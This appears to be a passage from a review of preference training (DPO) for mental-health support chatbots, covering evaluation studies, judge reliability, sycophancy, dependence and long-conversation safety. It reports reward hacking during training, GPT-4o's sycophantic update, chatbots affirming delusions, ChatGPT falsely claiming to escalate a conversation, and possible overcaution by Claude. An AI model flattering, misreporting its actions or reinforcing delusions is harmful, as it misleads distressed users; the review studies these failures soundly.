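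*LLUMI* (Kim, Ajit and colleagues, 2026) used votes instead of written criteria. Its data came from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum where people in crisis seek support from other users. Highly rated comments became the chosen replies, and poorly rated comments from the same discussion became the rejected ones. The researchers also paired popular human comments with replies from a fine-tuned model, using the model's replies as further rejected examples. This gave 4,390 pairs.

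Votes are easy to collect and come from people who have read the original post. But most voters are bystanders, and a comment they find moving may not help the person who asked for support. Kim and colleagues also warn that votes can reflect a comment's visibility or writing style.

In *Empathy by Design*, a study of chatbots that advise people caring for a relative with dementia, Umucu, Solis and colleagues (2025) had a model write two replies to each of 1,000 questions. In their example prompt, one reply must have a rude, cold tone, use complex terms, prescribe medication or supplements and run to 200 tokens. The other must be friendly and simple, prescribe nothing and run to 100 tokens. Because the replies differ in length as well as tone, complexity and prescribing, a model could lower the DPO loss largely by learning to write shorter replies.

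The four studies also differ in who judged the tuned models and what they compared them with.

| Study | Models tuned | Judges of the final replies | Evidence on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.2 (3B), Llama 3.1 (8B) | GPT-4o; two psychotherapists for 200 comparisons | Therapists compared the best model with GPT-4o |
| Beikzadeh and colleagues | Mistral (7B) | GPT-5 as 50 patients; six clinicians for 100 questions; crowd workers | GPT-5 compared several versions; people compared only some |
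| Kim and colleagues | Mistral (7B) | 210 lay readers | Readers rated replies from the model, the forum and a GPT model |
| Umucu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 (8B), Mistral (7B), DeepSeek-Qwen (7B) | Automatic measures | No safety score |

### Win rates and the length of replies

Zhang and colleagues trained their models in two ways, with plain DPO on the stored pairs and with iterative DPO. In each round of iterative DPO, the chatbot generates eight new replies to each message, a reward model trained on PsyCoPref selects the best and worst, and DPO trains the chatbot on that pair. The updated chatbot generates the replies for the next round.

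GPT-4o compared each model's replies with its own on the seven criteria. The table shows how often it preferred the Llama model's reply, first with no length limit and then with instructions to roughly match the length of GPT-4o's replies.

| Model | Win rate, no length limit | Win rate, similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, untuned | 28.5% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3B, plain DPO | 58.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3B, iterative DPO | 69.4% | 46.4% |
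| Llama 8B, untuned | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| Llama 8B, plain DPO | 72.9% | 49.3% |
| Llama 8B, iterative DPO | 87.0% | 77.0% |

Reply length accounts for much of the advantage over GPT-4o. After plain DPO, the larger Llama model won almost three-quarters of its comparisons with GPT-4o when it could write freely, but only about half when the replies were of similar length. Training still helped under the length limit, where plain DPO raised the win rate from 18.5% to 49.3%. Iterative DPO gave a clear lead over GPT-4o even with the limit.

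GPT-4o had also scored the training replies on these criteria, so the models could have learned to match its scoring preferences. The therapists' ratings partly ease this concern. In 200 comparisons between GPT-4o and the 8B model after iterative DPO, the therapists preferred the tuned model on nearly every criterion, and GPT-4o's judgments matched theirs in 82.5% of cases. They found GPT-4o clearer when there was no length limit, but the tuned model did better on clarity and on avoiding harm when the limit applied.

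The therapists' ratings are a favourable result for safety. However, the therapists compared the tuned model with GPT-4o, not with the untuned Llama, so their ratings do not measure how much safer DPO made Llama.

The win rate rose and then fell during plain DPO. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the training signal instead of improving. Training for too long could therefore undo some of the benefit.

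### What happens when training targets empathy alone

Empathy and safety can conflict because a reply can show understanding simply by agreeing with the user. A judge who considered only warmth might rate highly the invented reply that agreed with the sleepless user that her friends did not care about her.

Beikzadeh and colleagues tested this conflict by training several versions of Mistral on the same questions. One version used only empathy pairs. Another used multi-objective DPO, the weighted method described earlier, with equal weight on empathy and safety. A third, joint-loss DPO, combined the empathy and safety pairs in a single loss. The researchers also averaged the parameters of two models, one trained for empathy and one for safety.

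GPT-5 played 50 patient personas not used in training and compared the versions with one another, with untuned Mistral and with GPT-4o on 600 new questions. The personas' majority vote decided each comparison.

| Training | Win rate for empathy | Win rate for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on empathetic replies | 20.9% | 44.8% |
| DPO on empathy alone | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Averaged parameters | 52.5% | 58.4% |
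| Joint-loss DPO | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Multi-objective DPO | 77.6% | 62.6% |

Adding safety to the training lowered empathy by 16 points and raised safety by about 15. The empathy-only model still ranked above untuned Mistral and GPT-4o for safety, so training for empathy alone also improved safety, but by less than training for both.

A win rate of 62.6% means that GPT-5 picked this model's reply as the safer one in 62.6% of comparisons. It does not show what share of the replies were safe, because both replies in a comparison could have been safe or both dangerous. Beikzadeh and colleagues overlook this distinction when they infer from a later win rate of 74.1% that about a quarter of the model's replies fall short of patients' preferences.

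The safety advantage over untuned Mistral shrank when the researchers trained for all six criteria. The model trained only for empathy and safety had beaten untuned Mistral on safety by 69.8% to 29.7%. The six-criteria model had an average safety win rate of 52.3%, compared with 46.8% for untuned Mistral, and its advantage was not statistically significant. Beikzadeh and colleagues suggest that the extra criteria weakened the training's emphasis on safety.

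Yet the personas overwhelmingly preferred the six-criteria model's replies overall. Untuned Mistral won only 1.1% of its comparisons on overall preference. Patients' overall preference, at least as simulated by GPT-5, is therefore a very poor measure of safety.

Multi-objective DPO, unlike SafeDPO, lets a large enough gain in warmth make up for a loss of safety. Beikzadeh and colleagues nonetheless call safety non-negotiable and argue that including it in the reward prevents a model from sacrificing it for other goals.

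Toxicity classifiers scored the untuned and six-criteria models almost the same. Their average Perspective scores were 0.0363 and 0.0354, respectively. Mistral's supportive replies already contained so little abusive wording that tuning could hardly reduce it further.

### Why the baseline matters

When safety ratings compare two different kinds of writer, a large difference can be mistaken for a gain from DPO. Kim and colleagues asked lay readers to rate replies to posts from the suicide forum. For safety, readers rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the reply "avoids harmful, judgmental, or risky suggestions".

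The first round of ratings compared forum comments, replies from OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano model and replies from Mistral after fine-tuning and DPO on the vote data. Kim and colleagues then turned the readers' ratings into 675 new preference pairs, trained Mistral on them with DPO and ran a second round.

| Source of the reply | Safety, first round | Safety, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Forum comments | 3.148 | 2.950 |
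| GPT-5-nano | 4.524 | 4.590 |
| Tuned Mistral | 4.473 (first DPO model) | 4.487 (second DPO model) |

The first DPO model scored 1.325 points above the forum comments, a difference of 42%, so readers considered its replies much safer than those of ordinary forum users. The readers never rated Mistral before DPO, so it is unclear how much of this difference came from DPO. Untuned Mistral was already a chatbot that wrote polite, fluent replies, and it might have scored almost as well.

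GPT-5-nano's score makes this more plausible. It was not trained on the forum's votes, but its safety rating was slightly higher than the DPO model's in both rounds. Neither difference was statistically significant. Evidently, a model could get a high rating on this data without DPO.

The tuned model's style also suggests that much of its appeal to readers may have come from the polish Mistral had before the experiment. An automatic measure of formality, where higher means more formal, gave the forum comments 0.528 and the first DPO model 0.975. If the model had mainly learned to write like popular forum users, its style should have been closer to theirs.

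In the second round, the tuned model's advantage over forum comments grew from 42% to 52%, almost entirely because the forum comments received lower ratings. The increase exaggerates the model's progress, since its own safety score rose by only 0.014. The gap between the model and GPT-5-nano grew slightly.

On empathy, the first DPO model scored 4.358, compared with 4.268 for GPT-5-nano and 2.933 for the forum comments. The second DPO model also scored slightly above GPT-5-nano, but neither model's lead over it was statistically significant. This suggests only that a small model running on private computers can write replies that lay readers rate about as highly as those of a commercial one. That matters for privacy, one of the researchers' aims.

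Reply length may also have affected the ratings. The first DPO model averaged 239 words per reply, the second 331, and GPT-5-nano 155. GPT-5-nano's ratings were high, so readers did not simply favour the longest reply. The second DPO model also repeated itself more, which could tire a reader in distress even if it doesn't lower a safety rating.

To separate the effect of DPO from that of supervised fine-tuning, researchers would need ratings of replies from the same model before any tuning, after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO. The same readers should rate replies of similar length to the same posts, without knowing which version wrote them.

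### What automatic measures can detect

Umucu and colleagues compared each model with its own untuned version on 500 new questions about dementia care. They used a model judge to score empathy from 0 to 1 and estimated the school grade a reader would need to understand each reply.

| Model | Empathy before DPO | Empathy after DPO | Reading grade before | Reading grade after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
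| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.696 | 0.725 | 12.7 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen (7B) | 0.522 | 0.720 | 10.4 | 9.3 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.707 | 0.756 | 11.9 | 9.3 |

All three models scored higher for empathy and wrote more simply, though Llama's gain in empathy was small. (The article's text gives Llama's improvement as 0.71 to 0.83, which contradicts its results table.) The models' answers also became more consistent with the reference answers on three automatic measures of factual accuracy.

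DPO moved the models towards the style of the chosen replies, but no caregiver rated the models' replies, so the results do not show whether a caregiver would feel better supported. The formality measure also conflicts with the aim of the training. The researchers treated formality as a sign of politeness, but a warm reply that begins "I totally get it" is informal. Mistral's formality score fell from 0.964 to 0.856 while its empathy score rose.

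The study also left out the easiest safety test, which was to count how often each model prescribed medication or supplements before and after DPO. The rejected replies deliberately included such prescriptions. Without that count, the safety benefit of the training remains unknown.

Training for comfort can also weaken a reply's medical content. In *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, Tsai and Chen (2025) had a language model rewrite real exchanges between patients and doctors, adding emotion to the patients' questions and reassurance to the doctors' answers. They then trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model with the rewritten answers as the chosen replies and the doctors' original answers as the rejected ones.

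An automatic judge gave the model 0.55 for empathy before training, 0.67 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.70 after DPO. But instructing the untuned model to be more empathetic raised its score to 0.66. The DPO model's replies also shared fewer words with the doctors' answers, scoring 23.8 on a measure of word overlap, compared with 27.3 for the fine-tuned model. Word overlap is a crude test of medical knowledge, but the lower score makes sense because this version of DPO trained the model away from the doctors' answers, including any advice that the rewritten answers left out.

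### How well judges agree

Even professionals often disagree when they judge supportive replies. Beikzadeh and colleagues showed six licensed clinicians 100 patient posts, each with one reply from untuned Mistral and one from the six-criteria model, without saying which was which. As a group, the clinicians preferred the tuned model on every criterion, but by smaller margins on safety and overall preference than on empathy and the other therapeutic qualities.

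The researchers measured the clinicians' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.184 for safety and only 0.048 for overall preference. A single clinician's verdict would therefore be weak evidence, and there can be considerable disagreement even when a majority reaches the same verdict.

GPT-5's personas preferred the tuned model overall on practically all of the 100 posts, whereas a majority of clinicians did so on 64. Beikzadeh and colleagues report that GPT-5 matched the clinicians' majority on 70.3% of the posts without a tie, compared with 65.5% when they tested each clinician against the others. But GPT-5 chose the tuned model on every one of those posts, so the 70.3% is just the share of them on which most clinicians also chose it.

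On safety, GPT-5's choices did vary, and it agreed with the clinicians' majority 71.6% of the time, compared with 80.0% for individual clinicians. GPT-5 is therefore a useful judge of safety, but a weaker one than an individual clinician. The clinicians did not see the empathy-only model, so the measured trade-off between empathy and safety depends on GPT-5's judgement alone.

A model judge might do better if told which specific fault to look for. *DialogGuard* (Luo and Laban, 2025) tested judges on five kinds of psychosocial risk: insults, discrimination, privacy violations, mental manipulation and psychological harm. Mental manipulation means trying to influence a user's thoughts, feelings or decisions through deception, coercion or psychological exploitation. Psychological harm includes causing distress and undermining somebody's sense of worth. These two categories are much closer to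 psychological toxicity than a toxicity score is.

Each judge graded a reply from 0 to 2 for one kind of risk. Luo and Laban compared a single judge with three more elaborate designs. In one, a second judge reviewed the first judge's score and reasoning. In another, two models argued over whether a risk was present, and a third gave a verdict. In the last, one judge voted several times.

For each category, the test contained equal numbers of harmful and safe human-labelled replies from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows results with a DeepSeek model as judge. The first figure in each cell is the share of harmful replies it detected, and the second is the share of safe replies it wrongly flagged, calculated from the published precision and recall.

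| Design | Insults | Manipulation | Psychological harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 92% / 36% | 95% / 41% | 99% / 46% |
| Second judge reviews the first | 90% / 18% | 94% / 34% | 98% / 39% |
| Debate | 96% / 43% | 99% / 75% | 100% / 63% |
| Ten votes | 92% / 36% | 95% / 42% | 99% / 46% |

The judges missed very few harmful replies but raised many false alarms, especially for manipulation and psychological harm. Adding a second judge reduced the false alarms, while debate increased them. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-Plus also flagged too much. A list of suspicious words and phrases produced no false alarms for manipulation but caught only 14% of the manipulative replies, which confirms that vocabulary reveals little about manipulation.

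False alarms become a bigger problem when harmful replies are rare. If 1 reply in 100 were psychologically harmful, the design with a second judge would wrongly flag about 39 safe replies for each harmful one it found. It could help clinicians decide which conversations to read, but its raw count of harmful replies would be far too high. The error rates could also differ for a support chatbot, because the replies in PKU-SafeRLHF answer a wide range of requests, not specifically those from people in distress.

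### Crises and effects on users

Average ratings are weak evidence of how a model handles emergencies, because most of the test messages do not describe one. Only 529 (2%) of the 26,483 messages that Zhang and colleagues collected fall under crisis and safety concerns. After iterative DPO, the 8B model beat GPT-4o on overall quality for 83.1% of the test messages in this category when replies were of similar length. This comparison did not measure whether the model recognised the danger.

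An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how the two groups' ratings can differ. A client describes growing fears that relatives want to kill him or her and that strangers are poisoning food and water. The researchers prefer the tuned model's reply to GPT-4o's because it shows deeper empathy and invites the client to explore what triggers the fears. However, neither reply asks whether the client is safe or eating properly, or suggests a medical assessment. Both models were prompted to act as the therapist, which may explain the missing referral, but a clinician could reasonably find both replies inadequate.

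Kim and colleagues' forum posts concern suicide much more often, but lay readers may not notice when a reply misses a warning sign. The safety statement they rated also covers only what a reply suggests, so a kind message that overlooked a suicide plan could get full marks. Perceived safety is still worth measuring, since a reply that seems judgemental may discourage somebody from seeking help again, but it cannot replace a clinical check for missed risks.

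In all four studies, the main tests used single replies, and the judges were not the people who had asked for help. The judges could not see whether a user felt less alone the next day, contacted a friend or came to depend on the chatbot. The tests also did not cover harm that builds up over many messages.

Beikzadeh and colleagues cite a randomised trial of a purpose-built therapy chatbot that measured clinical outcomes, and they call for prospective clinical studies of models like theirs. Researchers could test DPO itself by randomly assigning people to the same chatbot with or without preference training, keeping clinicians available for emergencies, and comparing users' symptoms and the number of missed crises over several weeks.

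## Observation of chatbots in use and in long conversations

Over a long conversation or weeks of use, a chatbot may agree with a delusion, flatter the user, take the place of other people in the user's life, or handle a crisis worse than it would have at the start of the conversation. Training on ordinary preference pairs does not directly target these harms, because each label compares two replies at a single point in a conversation.

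### How a preferred reply can add to the harm

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and cheerfully says that he is invincible and can drive all day and night. A labeller could easily prefer a friendly reply that explores the idea to a blunt one that tells him to go to bed, especially if the labeller takes the message for a joke. If the user means it, the friendly reply supports the delusion, and his next message will probably build on it.

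Flattery can cause harm even if no single preference label is wrong. Someone who shares a first short story usually prefers encouragement, and a labeller may reasonably prefer the encouraging response too. But after fifty such responses, the writer can no longer tell whether the praise reflects the quality of the work or just the chatbot's habit of praising, and may quit a job because of it.

Emotional dependence is even harder to detect from a preference pair. "I'm here whenever you want to talk" sounds kinder to a lonely user than a suggestion that she ring her sister. Whether that reply harms her depends on whom she talks to over the following month, which the pair doesn't show.

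In a long crisis conversation, the meaning of a message can depend on something the user wrote an hour earlier. A question about rehoming a cat looks harmless, so a labeller who cannot see that the user has mentioned suicide will prefer the practical answer. OpenAI acknowledges a related failure in ChatGPT, which may point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

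Training can also turn a mild taste into a firm habit. Suppose that people choose the more flattering of two replies 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best model then multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by

(0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

which is about 58 when β = 0.1 and 2.25 when β = 0.5. If the two replies were equally likely at the start, the best model at β = 0.1 picks the flattering one 98% of the time. Real training stops short of this optimum, and other labels may push the other way. RLHF has the same optimum, so the problem is not specific to DPO.

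### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI says it trains its models with supervised fine-tuning, then with reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each reply. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. In an earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

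OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response, a decision it now calls wrong. The user trial was unlikely to correct the fault, because it relied on the same kind of approval that the new reward signal had encouraged.

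OpenAI did not attribute the update to DPO, so the case is evidence about preference labels in general. A developer who turned thumbs-up ratings into DPO pairs would introduce the same bias. OpenAI gives only an early assessment and no separate results for each change, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. According to Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*, the company says sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% in GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports at least 13 lawsuits alleging harm from GPT-4o, and notes that the reported links between long conversations and deaths do not establish that the chatbot caused them.

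### Replies to users who describe manipulation

Flattery matters more when the user is harming somebody else. In *The Company You Keep*, Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how four chatbots respond to users who describe manipulative, self-important or callous behaviour and ask for approval. They based 64 scenarios on the SD-3 questionnaire and wrote each at three levels of severity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted many of the resulting 192 prompts.

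In one scenario, a user tells their parents about a brother's risky finances and a sister's spending. At low severity, the user claims to be just answering honestly when the parents ask. At medium severity, the user brings these up while the family is discussing inheritance. At high severity, the user has hired somebody to lead the brother into bad investments.

GPT-4o sorted the replies into four types. A corrective reply challenges the behaviour, a reinforcing one approves of it, an ambivalent one does some of both, and a refusal declines to engage. Over 90% of all replies were corrective. The table gives the shares of reinforcing and ambivalent replies, in that order.

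| Model | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% / 3.1% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.6% / 9.4% | 0% / 1.6% | 0% / 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.5% / 12.5% | 1.6% / 10.9% | 0% / 9.4% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 23.4% / 14.1% | 6.3% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

No model approved of the worst behaviour. Qwen approved of 15 of the 64 low-severity cases and called the mildest version of the inheritance story "healthy and mature". This suggests that developers writing preference pairs would gain little from examples of obvious cruelty, and that the chatbots need training on behaviour that is easy to excuse.

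Some of the mild cases, however, arguably deserve approval. In one, an adult recalls stepping on ants at age six or seven, and a chatbot's reply counts as reinforcing if it calls this normal childhood curiosity. Claude's near-perfect score may therefore partly reflect excessive suspicion. Claude answered the mildest inheritance prompt with a list of "red flags", while GPT-5 agreed that honesty was natural and suggested fairer ways to phrase the remarks.

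The labels are fairly reliable for approval. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 82.7% of a sample of 55 replies. When Claude labelled the full set, it found about as many reinforcing replies as GPT-4o (32 compared with 29) but three times as many ambivalent ones.

Llama's corrective replies were the warmest, scoring more than eight times as high as Claude's for caring language. Henestrosa and colleagues suspect that too much warmth can hide the correction. Four models are too few to establish this, but the suspected effect resembles the conflict between empathy and safety when models are trained to give supportive replies.

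### Dependence and its effects on users

Over 1,200 psychologists answered an American Psychological Association survey in April 2026. The Hindustan Times reports that 36% said patients had become dependent on a chatbot, and 15% said patients had developed distorted thinking or delusions. These are shares of psychologists, so they do not show how common either problem is among patients. Many respondents also reported good effects, such as patients using chatbots to practise healthy ways of coping.

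Randomised trials can separate a chatbot's effect from the loneliness that may have led somebody to use it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* describes trials with about 3,500 people. The researchers used a DPO-derived loss to find a vector for relationship-seeking behaviour. They then used the vector to make chatbots more or less relationship-seeking and followed participants for up to four weeks.

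People enjoyed the relationship-seeking chatbots more at first, but this appeal declined. Over the same period, people showed more signs of attachment and a stronger wish for future AI companionship. A month of regular use did not detectably improve their psychological and social health. Moderately relationship-seeking chatbots produced the most attachment, so removing only the most extreme replies from the training data might leave in the kind that most encourages it.

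The trials help explain why a rating given straight after a reply is a poor guide to dependence. The rating measures how much the user liked the reply, and in these trials liking fell while attachment rose.

Henestrosa and colleagues also cite an article in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found that sycophantic AI promoted dependence and made people less willing to resolve conflicts. The harm can therefore extend to people who never use the chatbot.

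### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often ChatGPT's users show signs of serious distress, covering psychosis or mania, suicide or self-harm, and emotional reliance. OpenAI defines emotional reliance as possible signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations.

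| Area | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Reduction in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Automated test score, earlier GPT-5 → updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The 0.15% for suicide covers users with explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* gives a figure of 800 million weekly users for this period, so 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI warns that its estimates could change considerably because such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

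The company estimates that, in actual use, the update gives 65% fewer replies that fall short of its standards in the first two areas, and about 80% fewer in the third, than the August 2025 version of GPT-5.

OpenAI wrote the standards, chose the test conversations and built the automated graders. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance focus on cases where existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. This makes the tests demanding but also favours the updated model. If a developer selects conversations because the old model did badly on them, part of the poor performance is due to chance, and almost any new model will look better.

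The clinicians' ratings are more independent than the automated ones and show a smaller improvement. On emotional reliance, the automated failure rate fell by 94%, from 50% to 3%, whereas clinicians found 42% fewer undesired replies from the newer model than from GPT-4o. The two figures need not match, because they come from different conversations and use different older models for comparison. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies.

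Clinicians also wrote ideal replies for OpenAI and rated the safety of replies from different models. These results show that further training and product changes can improve how a chatbot handles distress, but the improvement can't be attributed to any particular method because OpenAI says only that it "post-trains" the model.

A later OpenAI update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), concerns danger that emerges gradually. It reports that safe replies in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gives no underlying rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. Digital Trends cites clearer figures from October 2026, when newer models followed OpenAI's policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for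 an earlier model.

### Independent tests of long conversations

Nicholls and colleagues, psychologists and psychiatrists in New York and London, tested five chatbots with a simulated user called Lee. According to Futurism's *Certain Chatbots Vastly Worse For AI Psychosis, Study Finds*, Lee is at first harmlessly curious about whether the world is a computer simulation and gradually becomes convinced that it is. The researchers gave each chatbot none, some or all of this history, then sent them all the same worrying messages.

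According to The Insider's Russian-language account, *Чат-боты Grok, ChatGPT-4o и Gemini склонны усиливать бредовые идеи в разговоре*, the full history had 116 messages. The 16 test messages covered subjects such as suicide, cutting off relatives and stopping psychiatric medication. With more history, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro became more dangerous, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant tried harder to bring Lee back to reality. Longer conversations therefore do not inevitably make chatbots less safe.

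The chatbots also failed in different ways. GPT-4o mostly confirmed Lee's beliefs, while Grok elaborated on them. Gemini tried to discourage Lee from dangerous acts using arguments that accepted the simulated world. A labeller judging a single reply might well prefer Gemini's approach because it discourages the act, even though it leaves the delusion intact.

The study had not been peer reviewed when Futurism reported on it, and it used a single simulated user. *SimAI* (2026) applied the same scoring to 42 simulated users and three of the models, and again found GPT-4o the riskiest and Claude Opus 4.5 the safest. Newer models still differ widely. *DelusionEval* (2026) measures how far models endorse delusions, and gives Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 12.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 32.1 and Grok 4.20 62.3.

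A chatbot that affirms a delusion may still be able to criticise it. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) took claims that chatbots had affirmed in conversation and presented them on their own, and the chatbots criticised them correctly. Telling a chatbot mid-conversation to be honest also produced criticism, but within a few turns it went back to agreeing. Luthra suggests that the chatbot continues the pattern of its own earlier replies, but did not test this explanation, and most of the small experiments used one model. If the explanation is right, preference pairs with one-message prompts train the chatbot in a situation where it already criticises delusions well.

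Recognising distress is not the main difficulty either. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares matched conversations in which a user becomes increasingly distressed, with or without a delusion. OLMo-3-7B, Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-8B intervened less often when the user was deluded. However, when asked to assess the user's distress before replying, they rated it as moderate in at least 88% of final turns, with or without a delusion.

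*DistressBench* (2026) found a similar gap in 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm written by licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors. The strongest model failed to direct the user to help in 15.9% of the conversations in which it recognised a crisis. Models scored 68.5% on multi-turn tasks and 74.2% on single-turn tasks. The clinicians agreed too little on individual turns to show where the longer conversations went wrong.

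The company mpathic, which tests chatbots with clinicians, ran 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns on six major models. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than unclear cases. Outside mental health, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, spread the answer options to medical questions over several turns and found that 17 models became less accurate and gave in more often to wrong suggestions.

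### DPO in released chatbots

Some developers do report using DPO to train released chatbots. The *Olmo 3* developers used it between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes using it after supervised fine-tuning, with safety data that included hostile prompts and harmless prompts resembling dangerous ones. Meta found that pairs of preferred and rejected replies worked especially well when the model's internal vectors for the two replies were nearly at right angles. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that DPO can backfire when the model represents the two replies similarly.

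For Llama 4, released in 2025, Meta moved DPO to the end of training, after reinforcement learning, and used it lightly to correct remaining problems with reply quality. Meta did not present this stage as a safety measure.

Whether a chatbot went through DPO is a poor guide to how it will treat a deluded user. Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1 both had a DPO stage, and the small versions tested in *Lost in Delusion* intervened less when the user was deluded. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model from the same Meta family, intervened more. Size or training data could explain the difference. To isolate DPO's effect, a developer would have to run the same long conversations on one model before and after its DPO stage.

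### Preference pairs made of conversations

A developer can train late replies without changing the DPO loss by using a long conversation as the prompt. Both candidate replies then follow the same messages, for example sixty of them, and the labeller can see the mention of suicide that changes the meaning of the question about the cat. This addresses poor handling of a late message but does not teach the chatbot to avoid the earlier replies that led to that message, because they are part of the fixed prompt.

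Comparing two whole conversations would cover the earlier replies too. The log-ratio in the loss then becomes a sum over the chatbot's turns:

sum over turns t of log π(reply_t | history_t)/π_ref(reply_t | history_t)

The user's messages drop out of the loss because the chatbot does not write them. But the derivation of DPO does not work unchanged for conversations, because each turn has its own history and therefore its own Z(x). Once two conversations diverge, the β log Z(x) terms no longer cancel.

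In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) changed the penalty for departing from the reference model so that the normalising term is the same for every history, and adjusted for differences in length. Their loss outperformed ordinary DPO on three sets of multi-step tasks for AI agents, none of which involved people seeking support.

Summing over turns also hides which turn mattered. If one conversation ends well and another badly, the loss favours every reply in the first, including any flattery, and penalises every reply in the second. The outcome may also have been unrelated to the chatbot, for example if a friend phoned the user.

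*SDPO* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2025) finds the turn where a conversation went wrong, generates better continuations from that point and applies DPO to the decisive part. On SOTOPIA, a test built on simulated social situations, the tuned models outperformed GPT-4o and models trained with other versions of DPO. But SOTOPIA measures how well a model achieves its social goals and maintains relationships, and a model could improve on both by getting better at manipulation.

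Applying such a method to a crisis conversation would require labellers who can identify the faulty turn. *DistressBench* suggests this is hard even for clinicians, since their judgements of individual turns were too inconsistent to use.

### Safeguards that tuning cannot supply

DPO changes which words a chatbot is likely to produce, but it cannot give the chatbot a way to contact anybody, and the chatbot's replies can mislead users about this. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses over a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who came to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked to report it, ChatGPT falsely replied that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review. A labeller could easily have preferred this reassuring reply to an admission that ChatGPT could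 not escalate the conversation.

Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. A classifier that runs alongside the chatbot can detect risk without depending on the chatbot's replies, but someone must still decide how to respond to what it detects. In September 2025, OpenAI began using models that reason before replying for some conversations that showed acute distress, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). In May 2026, OpenAI added short notes that carry safety-related facts from one conversation to the next, since a later conversation may look harmless without them.

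*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a separate system that assesses risk throughout a conversation. The researchers found no statistically significant decline in its performance as conversations grew longer. This is encouraging, though the test could have missed a small decline.

Referral depends on having people who can respond. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name somebody the company may alert. According to Engadget, trained staff review each case before sending a notification, and OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour. The contact learns that the user has discussed suicide but does not receive the conversation. This protects the user's privacy but leaves the contact with very little information to act on. The feature does not help users who have nobody to name or who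 never switch it on.

Limits on use also depend on the product around the model. ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions, but users can ignore the suggestion. A firmer limit would reduce exposure for someone who talks to the chatbot all night, but it could also cut a person off mid-crisis, so it would have to be combined with risk detection and referral.

Protections for children depend first on knowing which users are children, and the wording of a message may not reveal this. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says that parents who use them receive safety notifications about their teenagers. A year after the controls were introduced, the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that promised safeguards were not working as described, Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT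 for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*.
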